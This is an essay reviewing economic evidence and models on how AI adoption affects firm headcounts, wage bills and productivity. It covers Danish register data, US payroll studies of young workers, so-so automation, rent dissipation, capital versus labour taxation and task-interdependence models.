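Firms that adopt AI are often already growing faster than others, so the result depends heavily on what researchers compare them with. A hypothetical firm with 100 employees might grow by 10% a year before adopting AI and by 6% a year afterwards, while a competitor without AI grows by 2% a year throughout.

| The adopter's headcount after two years compared with | Adopter | Benchmark | Apparent effect of AI |
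|---|---|---|---|
| Its own earlier trend | 112 | 121 | −7% |
| The competitor's growth from the same starting size | 112 | 104 | +8% |

The Danish study uses the first kind of comparison and subtracts any slowdown that non-adopters also had. Its weakness is that 2021 and 2022 were unusual years, when many firms were recovering from the pandemic. If adopters grew unusually fast in those years, they might have slowed more than non-adopters even without AI, and the method would count the difference as an effect of adoption. An adopter can be 11% below its trend and still be larger than it was in 2022.

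Kharazian and colleagues try to avoid the bias in the second comparison by comparing adopters with firms that adopted AI later, which should have been growing at a similar rate. The estimated change in headcount at light spenders is −0.6% relative to later adopters, but +6.5% relative to firms that never adopted AI, because the adopters were already growing faster than those firms.

The studies also cover different kinds of firm. The Danish survey represents ordinary firms across the economy, whereas almost two thirds of the American heavy spenders were in information, finance or professional and technical services. A young software firm that can produce more code for the same money may find many new customers, while an accounting practice with a fixed group of local clients may not replace the next clerk who leaves. Size cannot explain the disagreement, since the employment gains in the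 United States and the losses in Denmark were both at small firms. Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues (2026), in *Who Adopts AI?*, find that size, digital infrastructure and workforce education all help to predict which Danish firms adopt AI and related technologies.

Headcounts are more reliable in Denmark, where the register records who was paid. Revelio infers employment from online profiles, and it weights the data because some occupations use them much more than others. People may also be quicker to add a new job to their profile than to mark an old one as finished. These errors distort the comparison only if they differ between adopters and other firms, which could happen when firms hire rapidly.

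The Danish result is therefore the better guide to a typical small firm, and the American result to a fast-growing technology company, but neither is a good estimate of AI's own effect.

### Larger companies and the rest of Europe

In *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, Rice and Guerrini (2026) studied listed companies around the world. They used a language model to search 340,000 earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with investors, for signs that a company was actually using AI. They counted a company as an adopter if these signs appeared in two consecutive quarters. They paired 1,296 adopters with companies that never adopted AI but were in the same sector and had similar size, profits and past growth.

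| Change in yearly growth at adopters, relative to matched firms | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | −0.3 points (not significant) | **−0.7 points** |
| Revenue | **−1.8 points** | +0.7 points (not significant) |
| Revenue per employee | **−1.4 points** | +1.6 points (marginally significant) |

The figures in bold are statistically significant. Before ChatGPT's release, adopters' revenue grew more slowly while their employment hardly changed, which fits investment that had not yet paid off. After the release, employment grew more slowly and revenue per employee improved. Over the whole period, the slowdown in hiring was largest at companies in the middle third by assets and too small to detect at the largest ones.

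Companies may talk about AI without using it, and those planning to cut staff have a reason to mention it to investors. But the researchers found a larger effect when they required stronger evidence of use, which suggests that misclassified companies had diluted the result. The effect was smaller but still present when they left out American technology companies.

Other European evidence shows no loss of jobs. In *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (2026), Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues studied more than 12,000 firms in the European Union and the United States. To separate the effects of AI from existing differences between firms that adopt it and firms that don't, they predicted each European firm's adoption from how widely similar American firms used AI. They found that adoption raised labour productivity by 4% without reducing employment. The European Central Bank reached a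 similar conclusion by comparing firms that did and did not use AI, allowing for differences such as size, age and profitability, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI not yet replacing jobs in Europe, ECB study finds* (2026). These results make a large fall in employment unlikely, but they do not rule out a small one, because the Danish accounts did not show a gap that appeared in the monthly register.

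### What executives expect

Some researchers ask firms directly how AI has affected their employment, which avoids the need for a comparison group. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. About 69% of the firms used AI, but nine in ten executives said it had not affected employment over the previous three years.

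They expected larger effects over the next three years. On average, they predicted that AI would raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and reduce employment by 0.7%. About half of the productivity gain would therefore go into producing more, and the other half into employing fewer people. They expected about two thirds of the reduction in employment to come from hiring less, according to NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026).

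American executives predicted that employment at their firms would fall by 1.2%, while American workers predicted a 0.5% rise. The executives' forecasts are probably more reliable, because they decide how many people to hire. But they used AI for only about an hour and a half a week, so their forecasts may be based as much on what they had heard about AI as on what they had seen it do.

The nearly 750 financial executives in Baslandze and colleagues' survey gave similar answers. Weighted to represent the US economy, their forecasts imply that AI would reduce employment by less than 0.4% in 2026. Firms with at least 500 employees expected a fall of 0.7%, and smaller firms expected a rise of about 0.1%.

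The executives expected larger changes in the kind of work people do. They predicted that routine clerical work would shrink by more than 2 percentage points as a share of employment over three years, mostly at large firms. These jobs made up 19% of employment at the average firm, so more than a tenth of them would go. Firms also expected to employ more engineers, data analysts and other technical staff, mostly at small firms. If a firm replaces a clerk who earns $50,000 with an analyst who earns $100,000, its wage bill rises even though it has automated clerical work.

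The US Census Bureau surveys a much broader range of firms. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, report that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025. Of those firms, two thirds said it helped employees with their tasks, and only 2% said it had reduced employment. In *AI and Employment* (2026), the economist Alex Tabarrok notes that slightly more, 2.3%, said it had increased employment. The figures were almost identical when the Bureau asked the same question two years earlier.

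AI can take over tasks without reducing headcount. About 10% of firms using AI told the Bureau that it performed a task an employee used to do, five times the share that reported fewer jobs. Among firms where AI had taken over tasks, the share reporting that it had taken over "a large number" of them rose from 2.4% to 7.1% in two years. That 7.1% amounts to roughly one US firm in 800 and is, as Tabarrok points out, still a small part of a small group.

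Employment seems to depend more on how firms use AI than on whether they use it. Bonney and colleagues found that employment tended to fall where firms had built AI into business functions or invested in it for their operations. After controlling for these two factors, they found no such tendency where employees used AI for individual tasks. The task model implies this pattern if building AI into a business function usually means automation and individual use usually means task complementarity. The pattern could also arise because firms already cutting costs invest more in AI.

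These surveys may miss some hiring that firms decided against. The Census question asks how AI affected total employment over the last six months. A manager who did not advertise a post may reasonably answer that AI had no effect, since nobody left. That could explain part of the difference between the surveys and the Danish register, where almost the whole gap came from less hiring.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

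If firms respond to AI by hiring less, young people should be among the first affected. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) looks for this effect in records from ADP, a large American payroll company. The main sample follows the same firms, which together employ between 3.5 and 5 million people, from January 2021 to June 2026. The paper sorts occupations into five equal groups using Eloundou and colleagues' ratings of exposure to AI. The data show each person's occupation, but not whether their employer uses AI.

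Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Relative to its starting level, young workers' employment was therefore 19% lower in the exposed occupations than in the others, compared with 15% lower a year earlier. Older workers show no comparable gap, and employment of all ages in the most exposed fifth of occupations still grew by about 4%.

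The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs. The rate at which young workers left their jobs fell in both exposed and unexposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used records of how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI system, to separate occupations where it mostly does the work from those where it mostly helps. Young people's employment fell where AI mostly does the work, but there was no such pattern where it mostly helps. This fits the distinction between automation and task complementarity, and is the best reason to think AI is at least part of the cause.

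#### Could something else explain the gap?

Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and the economists Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet have argued that this might explain the fall in hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues replied in February 2026, in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, that rates do not explain well why young workers in jobs exposed to AI did worse than others. In the August revision, their estimate barely changes when they control for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. But their measure of sensitivity predates 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how higher rates affected software firms.

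Education is a more serious problem. Young people's employment fell by 18 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth. The gap shrinks to 9 points after allowing for the share of graduates in each occupation. In the sample that starts in 2021, the same adjustment shrinks it from 19 points to 6, which is no longer statistically significant. Graduates may have had a hard time for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But AI may also be best at the knowledge people learn at university, in which case removing the effect of education also removes part of AI's effect. The data are not enough to tell which explanation is right, so a range of 6 to 19 points reflects the uncertainty better than either figure alone.

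Frank and colleagues found that jobs exposed to AI had started to do worse before ChatGPT was released in November 2022. The payroll data partly support this. Young workers in exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic, gaining 13 points on their peers by mid-2020, but they have since lost 30. The first 13 points of that loss reversed the earlier gain and had occurred by November 2022. The other 17 came afterwards and are harder to explain as a return to normal.

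Lambert and Schindler use online profiles and job advertisements to argue that remote work explains much of the pattern, perhaps because it makes juniors harder to train. But in the payroll data, allowing for remote work lowers the estimate only from 18 to 15 points.

The gap may also be smaller outside ADP's clients. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 2 points relative to the least exposed between 2022 and 2024, a change that was not statistically significant. In the payroll data, it fell by 13 points over the same period. In their summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues also acknowledge that estimates that adjust for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the details of the method. Earlier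 versions of the paper emphasised these estimates, but the 19% figure does not include this adjustment.

Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve, review the evidence in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* and conclude that AI's effects on the labour market "appear small and somewhat mixed". They accept that AI has had some effect on people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations, and they think most of the change is still to come. They did most of their analysis in June 2026, before the newest payroll figures and the final version of the Danish study came out.

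### From headcount to the wage bill

Most of these studies measure employment rather than pay. The following table estimates the change in the wage bill by combining each study's findings on employment and pay. Where a study did not measure pay, the estimate assumes that pay per person stayed the same.

| | Employment | Pay per person | Implied wage bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish firms that adopted in 2023, by late 2025 | −11% against trend | Hourly wages unchanged | −11% against trend |
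| Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbots, by end of 2024 | No clear change in hours | No clear change | Measured directly: no effect above 2% |
| US heavy AI spenders, average over two years | +10% | Not measured | +10% |
| Listed companies since ChatGPT | −0.7% a year | Not measured | −0.7% a year |
| Executives in four countries, forecast for three years | −0.7% | Not measured | −0.7% |
| Large US firms, forecast for 2026 | −0.70% | −0.28% | −1.0% |
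| Smaller US firms, forecast for 2026 | +0.08% | −0.36% | −0.3% |

The last two rows come from Baslandze and colleagues, who asked executives how AI would change employment and labour cost per worker. For 2025, the executives' answers imply a fall of less than 0.1% for both groups.

The payroll data on young workers also imply a small saving. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of ADP's sample, and 57% of them worked in the more exposed occupations at the start. A 19% shortfall in employment among those exposed young workers is therefore at most about 1.1% of all employees. If young workers earn two thirds of the average, the saving is about 0.7% of the wage bill, and less if AI caused only part of the shortfall. Base pay changed little, but the records leave out bonuses, overtime and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

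When firms stop hiring juniors, the fall in headcount generally overstates the saving in labour costs, because juniors earn less than other employees. Suppose a firm has 10 juniors who earn $50,000 and 90 other employees who earn $80,000. If it leaves five junior posts vacant, headcount falls by 5% but the wage bill falls by only 3.2%.

AI could also lower pay without creating a wage gap between firms that adopt it and firms that don't. As Bonin and colleagues point out in their presentation, firms in the same industry compete for the same workers. If AI lowered accountants' pay across Denmark, wage bills would fall at both groups of firms, and a comparison between them would miss the effect.

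The table also doesn't subtract what firms pay for AI. The median large firm in Baslandze and colleagues' survey expected to spend $300,000 on AI in 2026. If it has 500 employees who cost $80,000 each, a 1% cut in its wage bill saves about $400,000, or $100,000 more than it spends on AI. The median smaller firm expected to spend $12,500. If it has 30 employees at the same cost, a 0.3% cut saves only about $7,000, and the firm would have to recover the rest through higher sales or lower costs elsewhere.

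## Can automation save firms money but add little to productivity?

Small Danish firms that adopted AI hired fewer people, yet about half of all adopters said it had not been profitable. A possible explanation is so-so automation, which displaces workers but is only slightly cheaper than they were. Suppose a clerk's work on an invoice costs a firm $3. One AI system does the same work for $2.90 and another for $0.30. Clerks lose the same work either way, but the firm saves 3% with the first system and 90% with the second.

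The two systems can therefore move wages in opposite directions. In the earlier example, the stock of capital is fixed, labour does 60% of all tasks, and AI takes over 1% of all tasks. AI that is 3% cheaper than workers raises output by 0.03% and lowers wages by 1.6%. AI that is 90% cheaper raises output by 2.3% and wages by 0.6%.

So-so automation may be temporary. A firm switches as soon as AI is slightly cheaper than its clerks, and if the price of AI later falls from $2.90 to $0.30, the firm gets the rest of the productivity gain without displacing anyone else. Wages in the example would first fall and then rise above their original level, though the clerks who lost work in the first year may not be the people who gain later.

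Even the $2.90 system adds a little to productivity, as long as the clerk could produce $3 worth of something else in the same time. If she could not, the firm saves more than the economy does.

### When a job pays more than the worker could earn elsewhere

Some employers pay more than they would need to in a competitive labour market. They may want staff to work hard and stay, a union may have negotiated the rate, or a licence may keep other people out of the job. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, call this premium a rent. Rent dissipation is the loss of that premium when firms automate these jobs.

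Suppose a clerk costs her firm $27 an hour but could earn, and produce, only $20 an hour elsewhere. The firm compares the cost of AI with $27, but each hour of her time that AI frees adds only $20 worth of work to the economy.

| Cost of AI for an hour of her work | Firm gains | Clerk loses | Economy gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| $24.00 | $3.00 | $7.00 | −$4.00 |
| $18.90 | $8.10 | $7.00 | $1.10 |
| $2.70 | $24.30 | $7.00 | $17.30 |

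If automating an hour of work costs $24, the firm gains, but the economy spends $24 on computing, electricity and engineers to free an hour of labour worth $20. A competitor whose clerks earn $20 would not buy the same system, so firms tend to automate the jobs with the largest wage premiums first.

For small changes, and leaving out competition between displaced workers and everybody else, the paper's formula for the productivity gain comes to

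TFP gain = labour's share of income × fraction of its work automated × ((1 + ρ) × π − ρ)

where π is the firm's proportional saving and ρ is the premium. The first term in the last bracket is the firm's saving, and the second is the premium that workers lose. With a saving of 30% and a premium of 35%, as in the table's middle row, the lost premium offsets 86% of the saving.

These are also the paper's main figures for automation in the United States between 1980 and 2016, when it consisted largely of robots, specialised machinery and software. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that firms' savings would have raised TFP by 3%, but that the loss of well-paid jobs offset 90% of this gain, leaving 0.3%. The loss would have offset 60% of the gain if the premium was 20%, and automation would have made the economy slightly less productive if it was 50%.

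According to the same estimates, automation still raised GDP by 14%, while consumption rose by less than 0.5%. Most of the extra output went into producing the machines.

### Are these premiums real?

High pay may reflect skill instead. If any firm would pay the clerk $27 because she produces that much, AI at $24 saves the economy $3. The economy also saves $3 if she earns the extra $7 for unpleasant or dangerous work, because nobody has to do that work once the machine does it.

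Acemoglu and Restrepo looked for evidence to distinguish these explanations. They first compared wages within 500 groups of similar US workers. People near the bottom of each group's pay range probably earned no premium, so automation should have hurt them less than people higher up. When a group lost 10 percentage points more of its tasks to automation than another group, its relative wages fell by about 16% in the lower part of its pay range and by 25% to 30% between the 70th and 90th percentiles. At the very top, the fall was again about 16%, perhaps because machines could not do some of the best-paid work.

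They then checked whether automation had moved people out of the jobs that seemed to pay premiums. From differences in pay between industries and occupations, they estimated the premium in automated jobs at 39%. Some of this could reflect differences in skill, so they also compared the same people's pay before and after losing a job, which gave 20%. Even that may be a little high, since some of what people learn in a job is useful only to that employer and no longer raises their pay once they leave. Finally, they looked at how often people quit. Workers have a reason to keep a job that pays a premium, but less reason to stay if the high pay only makes up for bad conditions. Automation pushed people into jobs with higher quit rates, which suggests that the jobs they lost were ones they wanted to keep.

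This is good evidence that firms automated jobs that paid premiums, but the 90% offset is much less certain. It depends on a 30% saving that comes from research on industrial robots, which Acemoglu and Restrepo apply to every industry and technology. If machines had saved 50%, the loss would have offset about half of the gain. At a saving of 90%, as in the table's last row, it would have offset only 29%. Rents therefore offset a much larger share of the gain from so-so AI than from very cheap AI.

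The argument also requires that pay does not fully adjust. If the clerk could offer to work for $23, the firm would keep her instead of buying the $24 system, and both would be better off than if the firm automated. A union contract or a company pay scale may prevent this pay cut, and a firm that pays well to keep its staff motivated may not want to accept her offer.

### Taxes on workers and machines

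Taxes can also make a worker cost the firm more than the value of her time. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, estimate that the United States taxed labour at 25.5% in the 2010s, or 33.5% including the public benefits that people give up by working. It taxed equipment and software at about 10%, down from about 20% in 2000, and that rate fell to about 5% after a tax reform in 2017. About half of the decline before the reform came from rules that let firms deduct more of the cost of an investment immediately, instead of over several years.

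These deductions had begun to shrink, but a law passed in 2025 restored them in full and made them permanent for equipment and software. The Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025) estimates that the law cut the tax rate on companies' new equipment from 10.8% to 3.3%, and the rate on ready-made software from 20.2% to 1.8%. Acemoglu and colleagues used a different method, so the gap between their 5% and these rates does not show a change over time. Both sets of estimates put the tax on these assets far below the tax on labour.

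For example, an employee who costs a firm $30 an hour keeps about $22 after tax at 25.5%. Suppose AI can do her work for $28, and she values her free time at almost $22, so she stops working when the firm automates. The firm gains $2 and she loses almost nothing, but the government loses nearly $8 in tax. Automation has used $28 of resources to free time worth almost $22. If she took another job at the same pay, she would pay the same tax, and this loss would not arise. The tax argument depends on automation reducing employment, whereas the argument about premiums holds even if everybody finds new work.

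The tax cuts for capital have probably changed few decisions to automate by themselves. Software loses about a quarter of its value each year, which is most of the cost of using it. The tax applies only to the return above that, so cutting it from 10% to 5% makes software less than 1% cheaper to use. For business assets as a whole, the Congressional Research Service estimates that the 2025 law lowered the cost of use by 2.3% and will raise investment by about 1.4%. A tax cut of this size changes a firm's decision only where automation saves almost nothing. For example, a machine that cost $3.05 per invoice would then cost $2.98, slightly less than a clerk at $3.

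The Tax Foundation, a US research group, argues that the tax code does not favour automation. Firms can deduct all their wage costs from their profits, and the 2025 law only gave equipment and software the same treatment. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, also rejects the claim that the United States undertaxes capital relative to labour. The Tax Foundation has a point about taxes on profits, and firms that rent AI can generally deduct the fees as they deduct wages. But the deduction does not remove the payroll and income taxes included in the 25.5%, which account for most of the difference between taxes on labour and capital.

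### Would less automation be better?

Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that the best tax rates would be about 18% on labour and 27% on capital. Switching to these rates from those of the 2010s would reduce the range of automated tasks by 4.1% and raise employment by 4%. People's welfare would rise by the equivalent of only 0.38% more consumption, partly because they would have less free time.

In comments published with the paper, the economists Lawrence Katz and Eric Zwick questioned how little investment falls in the model when taxes on capital rise. The paper assumes that a 1% rise in the after-tax return increases the supply of capital by 0.65%. Zwick cites estimates between 6% and 14%, though these come from a temporary tax break. If the true response is anywhere near those estimates, taxing capital more heavily would reduce investment far more than the model predicts.

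Zwick also points to evidence that firms' wage bills rose when tax breaks led them to buy more equipment. Some of that equipment was evidently used alongside workers or helped the firms grow. In one study he cites, firms employed more skilled workers and fewer unskilled ones, so a larger wage bill did not mean that everybody gained.

Katz adds that a firm facing foreign competitors may need even small savings to survive. In France, automation raised employment in industries that competed internationally, but not in others. He also warns that a technology can look so-so at one firm and still be valuable to the economy, so a government that discouraged it early might prevent later benefits. Driverless lorries, for example, might save a haulage company little at first, but later make it possible to sell perishable food much further away and create jobs in local delivery.

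If taxes on capital can't be raised, Acemoglu and colleagues propose a tax of about 10% on automating tasks where people still have an advantage. Firms would then automate these tasks only if doing so cut costs by more than about 10%. Employment would rise by 1.1%, but output would fall by 0.1%. Katz and Zwick doubt that tax officials could identify the right tasks. Zwick notes that consultants already help firms relabel parts of buildings as equipment to deduct the cost sooner.

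Proposals to tax AI itself have multiplied in 2026. Fortune (2026) describes ideas for taxes on computing and on tokens, alongside calls from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the investor Vinod Khosla for large tax cuts for workers. A 10% tax on AI would raise the cost of the $2.90 system to $3.19, so the firm would keep its clerk, while the $0.30 system would cost $0.33 and still replace her. Such a tax would mostly stop so-so automation, but it would also make AI more expensive where it displaces no one, such as when it helps workers or replaces older software. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, expect taxation to shift away from labour, but want taxes on AI to distinguish the services people consume from the capital firms use in production. Lower payroll taxes would narrow the gap without anyone having to decide which software counts as automation.

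### Is AI so-so?

In 2019, Acemoglu and Restrepo cited automated customer service as an example of a so-so technology, because people generally considered it poor. They thought AI might also be a so-so technology in tasks that were difficult for machines. They offered no measurements, and AI has improved greatly since then.

For some work, AI is now much better than "so-so" automation. A physicist paid $50 an hour costs $400 a day, while GPT-6 Astra's correct answers to problems that would take the physicist a day cost $2.37 each. Paying for an hour of checking on each of its 50 answers, one of which was wrong, raises the cost per correct answer to about $53, which is still 87% less. The benefit is less clear in customer support, where Salesforce's reported saving per job was small and Klarna went back to hiring people after service got worse.

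A firm's saving can also exceed the economy's when automation makes service worse. If a chatbot saves a company $3 on an enquiry but wastes ten minutes of a customer's time, and the customer values that time at $20 an hour, the customer loses $3.33, which doesn't appear in the company's accounts. Supermarket self-checkouts also take up customers' time, because shoppers do part of the cashier's work without pay. The Tax Foundation objects that this kind of example ignores what cashiers can do once they are free. The objection is fair if the cashiers find work of similar value, but it leaves out the shoppers' time.

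If AI were mostly so-so automation, firms that adopted it would employ fewer people and produce little more per worker. The Danish firms partly fit this description, though weak business may explain both their hiring and their disappointing returns. But Aldasoro and colleagues found higher productivity and no loss of employment among European firms that adopted AI. AI in general therefore doesn't seem to be so-so. The description fits best where people must check most of the output, or where a firm accepts worse quality because the harm falls on its customers.

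### Who keeps the savings?

Suppose a clerk's work costs $3 an invoice, and an AI supplier can do the same work at a total cost of $0.30. The saving is $2.70 an invoice, and who receives it depends on competition.

| | AI supplier | Firm | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI supplier, charging $2.90 | $2.60 | $0.10 | $0 |
| Competing AI suppliers, but a firm without close rivals | $0 | $2.70 | $0 |
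| Competing AI suppliers and competing firms | $0 | $0 | $2.70 |

In the first case, AI looks so-so to the firm, although it saves the economy 90%. A firm's own saving can therefore understate or overstate the economy's gain. The economy's gain doesn't help the clerks here, because the firm has no reason to cut its price and no extra orders to fill.

Current prices suggest that suppliers are not taking most of the saving on each task. OpenAI charges $2.37 for an answer, and would charge far more if it could get anything close to the cost of a physicist's day. Suppliers may take more of the saving if a few of them come to dominate, or if firms build their systems around one model and find it expensive to switch.

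It is harder to tell how much of the savings firms pass on to customers. The evidence on French exporters that bought robots was mixed, and prices clearly fell only when larger employers were given more weight. Prices should fall faster with AI, because rivals can copy it more quickly. The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* forecasts that the gains from AI will keep going disproportionately to owners of capital, but it does not separate AI suppliers from the firms that use AI.

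Employees may receive part of the saving too. Support agents who were paid bonuses for handling more chats probably did, but Danish workers who saved time with chatbots saw no effect on their pay. For workers as a whole, it matters most whether customers benefit, because lower prices increase sales, which leads firms to hire people for the tasks that remain.

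## What does the model leave out, and would it change the answer?

Acemoglu's forecast that AI will raise TFP by at most 0.66% in ten years counts only what firms save on tasks that AI takes over or helps with. It leaves out new kinds of work, improvements to existing machines and faster scientific research. It also treats tasks as separate and assumes that the total change is small. Critics say these omissions make the forecast far too low, and they are probably right about economic growth. But faster growth does not always save firms more on labour, and some of the omitted effects would increase their labour spending.

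### New tasks, better machines and research

In *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, Maxwell Tabarrok objects that Acemoglu names four channels through which AI can affect production but estimates only two, automation and task complementarity. Acemoglu sets aside the deepening of earlier automation, in which machines get better at tasks they already do, because generative AI affects different tasks from those that robots and older software took over. Tabarrok replies that the technology behind chatbots also improves robots, self-driving cars and credit-card fraud detection. Fraud detection is a good example because banks already used software for it, but self-driving cars are a weaker one because they replace drivers and so count as new automation.

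Acemoglu accepts that new tasks could matter more for wages and productivity than savings on existing ones. He leaves them out of his total partly because some may be harmful, such as producing misinformation or manipulative advertising. Using research on social media, he estimates that harmful tasks could add 2% to GDP while lowering welfare by 0.72%. Maxwell Tabarrok points out that Acemoglu gives no evidence that harmful new tasks will outweigh useful ones. The criticism is fair, because Acemoglu claims to cover the macroeconomics of AI. But Tabarrok writes that the paper would be "pretty good" if its title referred only to the cost savings from automation, and those savings matter most for labour costs.

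New tasks give people more work, so counting them would raise the GDP forecast but reduce the saving on labour. Korinek and colleagues assume in their modest scenario that AI creates one new task for people for every two it automates. The labour share then falls from 60% to 59.4% by 2030. Their formula implies that without the new tasks it would fall to about 58.7%, more than twice as far. Better machines also raise the labour share when σ is below 1.

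Acemoglu left out AI's effect on research because he thought large scientific advances from AI were unlikely within ten years. This now looks like the weakest of his reasons. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that AI was advancing about twice as fast at Anthropic by October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times and notes that METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI itself. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. AI research at one company may also speed up much more than research in general.

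If AI raised TFP growth from 1% to 2% a year, after ten years TFP would be about 10% higher than without AI, a gain roughly fifteen times Acemoglu's forecast. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) compare AI with the light bulb, which raised productivity growth only while people were still adopting it. They consider AI's effect on innovation a crucial open question, because an invention that helps people make further inventions can raise growth for much longer.

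Korinek and colleagues expect AI to add little to the stock of ideas by 2030. Even in their extreme scenario it adds only 0.6%, because research still depends on physical work and its benefits take decades to build up. They describe this estimate as a likely lower bound, since their model leaves out the possibility that research improves AI itself.

Faster research would not necessarily reduce labour's share of firms' costs. In this model, new ideas make people more productive in every task, but wages rise almost as much, so firms spend about the same share of their income on labour. Research would lower that share mainly by producing AI that can take over more tasks.

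### What happens when the savings are very large?

Hulten's theorem is exact only for very small changes, but AI might make half of all tasks, measured by cost, almost free. If the other half cost the same as before, the cost of the product as a fraction of its old cost is

C = ( 0.5 × p^(1−σ) + 0.5 )^(1/(1−σ))

where p is the new cost of the cheaper tasks as a fraction of their old cost. If σ is 0.5 and the tasks become free, C is 0.5², or 0.25. The product costs a quarter of what it did, and not zero, because the firm still has to pay for the other tasks. Paying for only half of the tasks cuts the cost in half. The firm also uses the free tasks so heavily that it needs only half as much of the others for each unit, which halves the cost again.

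| Fall in the cost of half the tasks | Fall in the product's cost, by Acemoglu's formula | Exact fall, with σ at 0.5 | Share of spending that still goes to those tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 5.1% | 49% |
| 50% | 25% | 27% | 41% |
| 90% | 45% | 57% | 24% |
| 100% | 50% | 75% | 0% |

The formula works well unless the saving is very large, in which case it predicts too small a fall in cost. If economists measure the saving in logarithms, as Korinek and colleagues do, the formula predicts too large a fall, and implies that making some tasks free would make the whole product free.

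The result depends heavily on σ. The product's cost falls to half if σ is 0, to 42% if it is 0.2, and to zero if it is 1. Korinek and colleagues' value of 0.5 traces back to an estimate for three broad groups of occupations, and other estimates range from below 1 to above it. σ may be much lower within a single firm. If the bookkeeping firm could do its posting for nothing but spent as long on client work as before, the cost of a set of accounts would fall from $150 to $75, not to the $37.50 that a σ of 0.5 implies.

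For the economy as a whole, the gain also depends on whether people can change jobs. If a product costs a quarter as much to make, the same workers and machines can produce four times as much, but only if everyone who did the automated tasks moves to the remaining ones. If none of them can move and σ is 0.5, output only doubles.

Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) describes a calculation by the economist Charles Jones in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by only 19%. The formula gives this result if σ is 0.2 and no displaced workers move to other work. If all of them moved, GDP would rise by 138%. Jones's figure is therefore best read as the gain before displaced workers find other work.

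### When one task depends on another

In the task model, a firm can decide whether a worker or a machine does each task by comparing costs one task at a time. This method can fail if a mistake in one task ruins the others. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a theory of such work, named after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In his theory, a product's value depends on the qualities of all its tasks multiplied together.

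Suppose a product worth $1,000 takes five steps, and one mistake makes it worthless. If people do each step correctly 99% of the time, the product is worth $951 on average. An AI system that does one of the steps correctly 90% of the time lowers this to $865, so the firm loses money even if it saves $50 in wages. But if people did the other four steps correctly only 80% of the time, the same AI system would lower the product's average value by $37, and the $50 saving would more than cover the loss. Unreliable AI therefore costs firms more when their staff do the other steps well.

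Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb apply this theory to automation and add that workers can use the time they save to do their other tasks better. For example, a worker divides her day equally between four tasks, and AI can do any of them as well as she does now. The table uses invented figures to show the value of the work she and the AI do in a day, under two assumptions about how much extra time improves a task.

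| Tasks that AI does | Quality is proportional to time | Quality rises with the square root of time |
|---|---|---|
| None | $400 | $400 |
| One | $948 | $616 |
| Two | $1,600 | $800 |
| Three | $1,600 | $800 |
| All four | $400 | $400 |

When AI does two tasks, the worker spends twice as long on each of the others. If doubling the time doubles the quality, the value of the day's work quadruples. The firm still pays her $240 a day, so its wage bill does not change, but its labour cost per dollar of output falls from 60 cents to 15 cents, or to 30 cents under the second assumption.

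Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure measures overstate displacement if they simply add up the tasks AI can do. Partial automation may even raise a worker's pay, because her remaining tasks become more valuable. In the example, the firm saves her wage only when AI does all four tasks, and it then loses the improvements she was making. A better AI system could make those improvements itself, so this protection for workers may not last.

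The theory also implies that a firm may need to automate several tasks together to profit. Suppose AI costs $580 a day per task. Under the first assumption, automating one task adds only $548, but automating two adds $1,200 at a cost of $1,160. Under the second assumption, the first task adds $216 and the second only $184, so if automating one task would not pay, automating both would not either. The second assumption seems closer to most office work, since spending twice as long on a letter rarely makes it twice as good.

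One reason saved time may not reduce the wage bill is that workers may use it to do better work. Conversable Economist's *Can AI tools be pro worker* (2026) gives an example from its author's job running an economics journal, which he has done since the late 1980s. He used to walk to the library stacks to find the articles that authors cited, but the internet made this so much easier that he now checks many more of them. Most Danish chatbot users likewise spent the time they saved on other tasks.

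#### Chains of tasks

The order of the tasks matters too. Suppose a job consists of six ten-minute steps, and somebody needs eight minutes to check the AI's work each time the job passes from AI back to a person. If AI can do only the first, third and fifth steps, it saves 30 minutes of work but requires 24 minutes of checking, so the firm gains six minutes. If AI can later do the second and fourth steps as well, it can do the first five in a row. This saves 50 minutes and requires one eight-minute check, so the firm gains 42 minutes.

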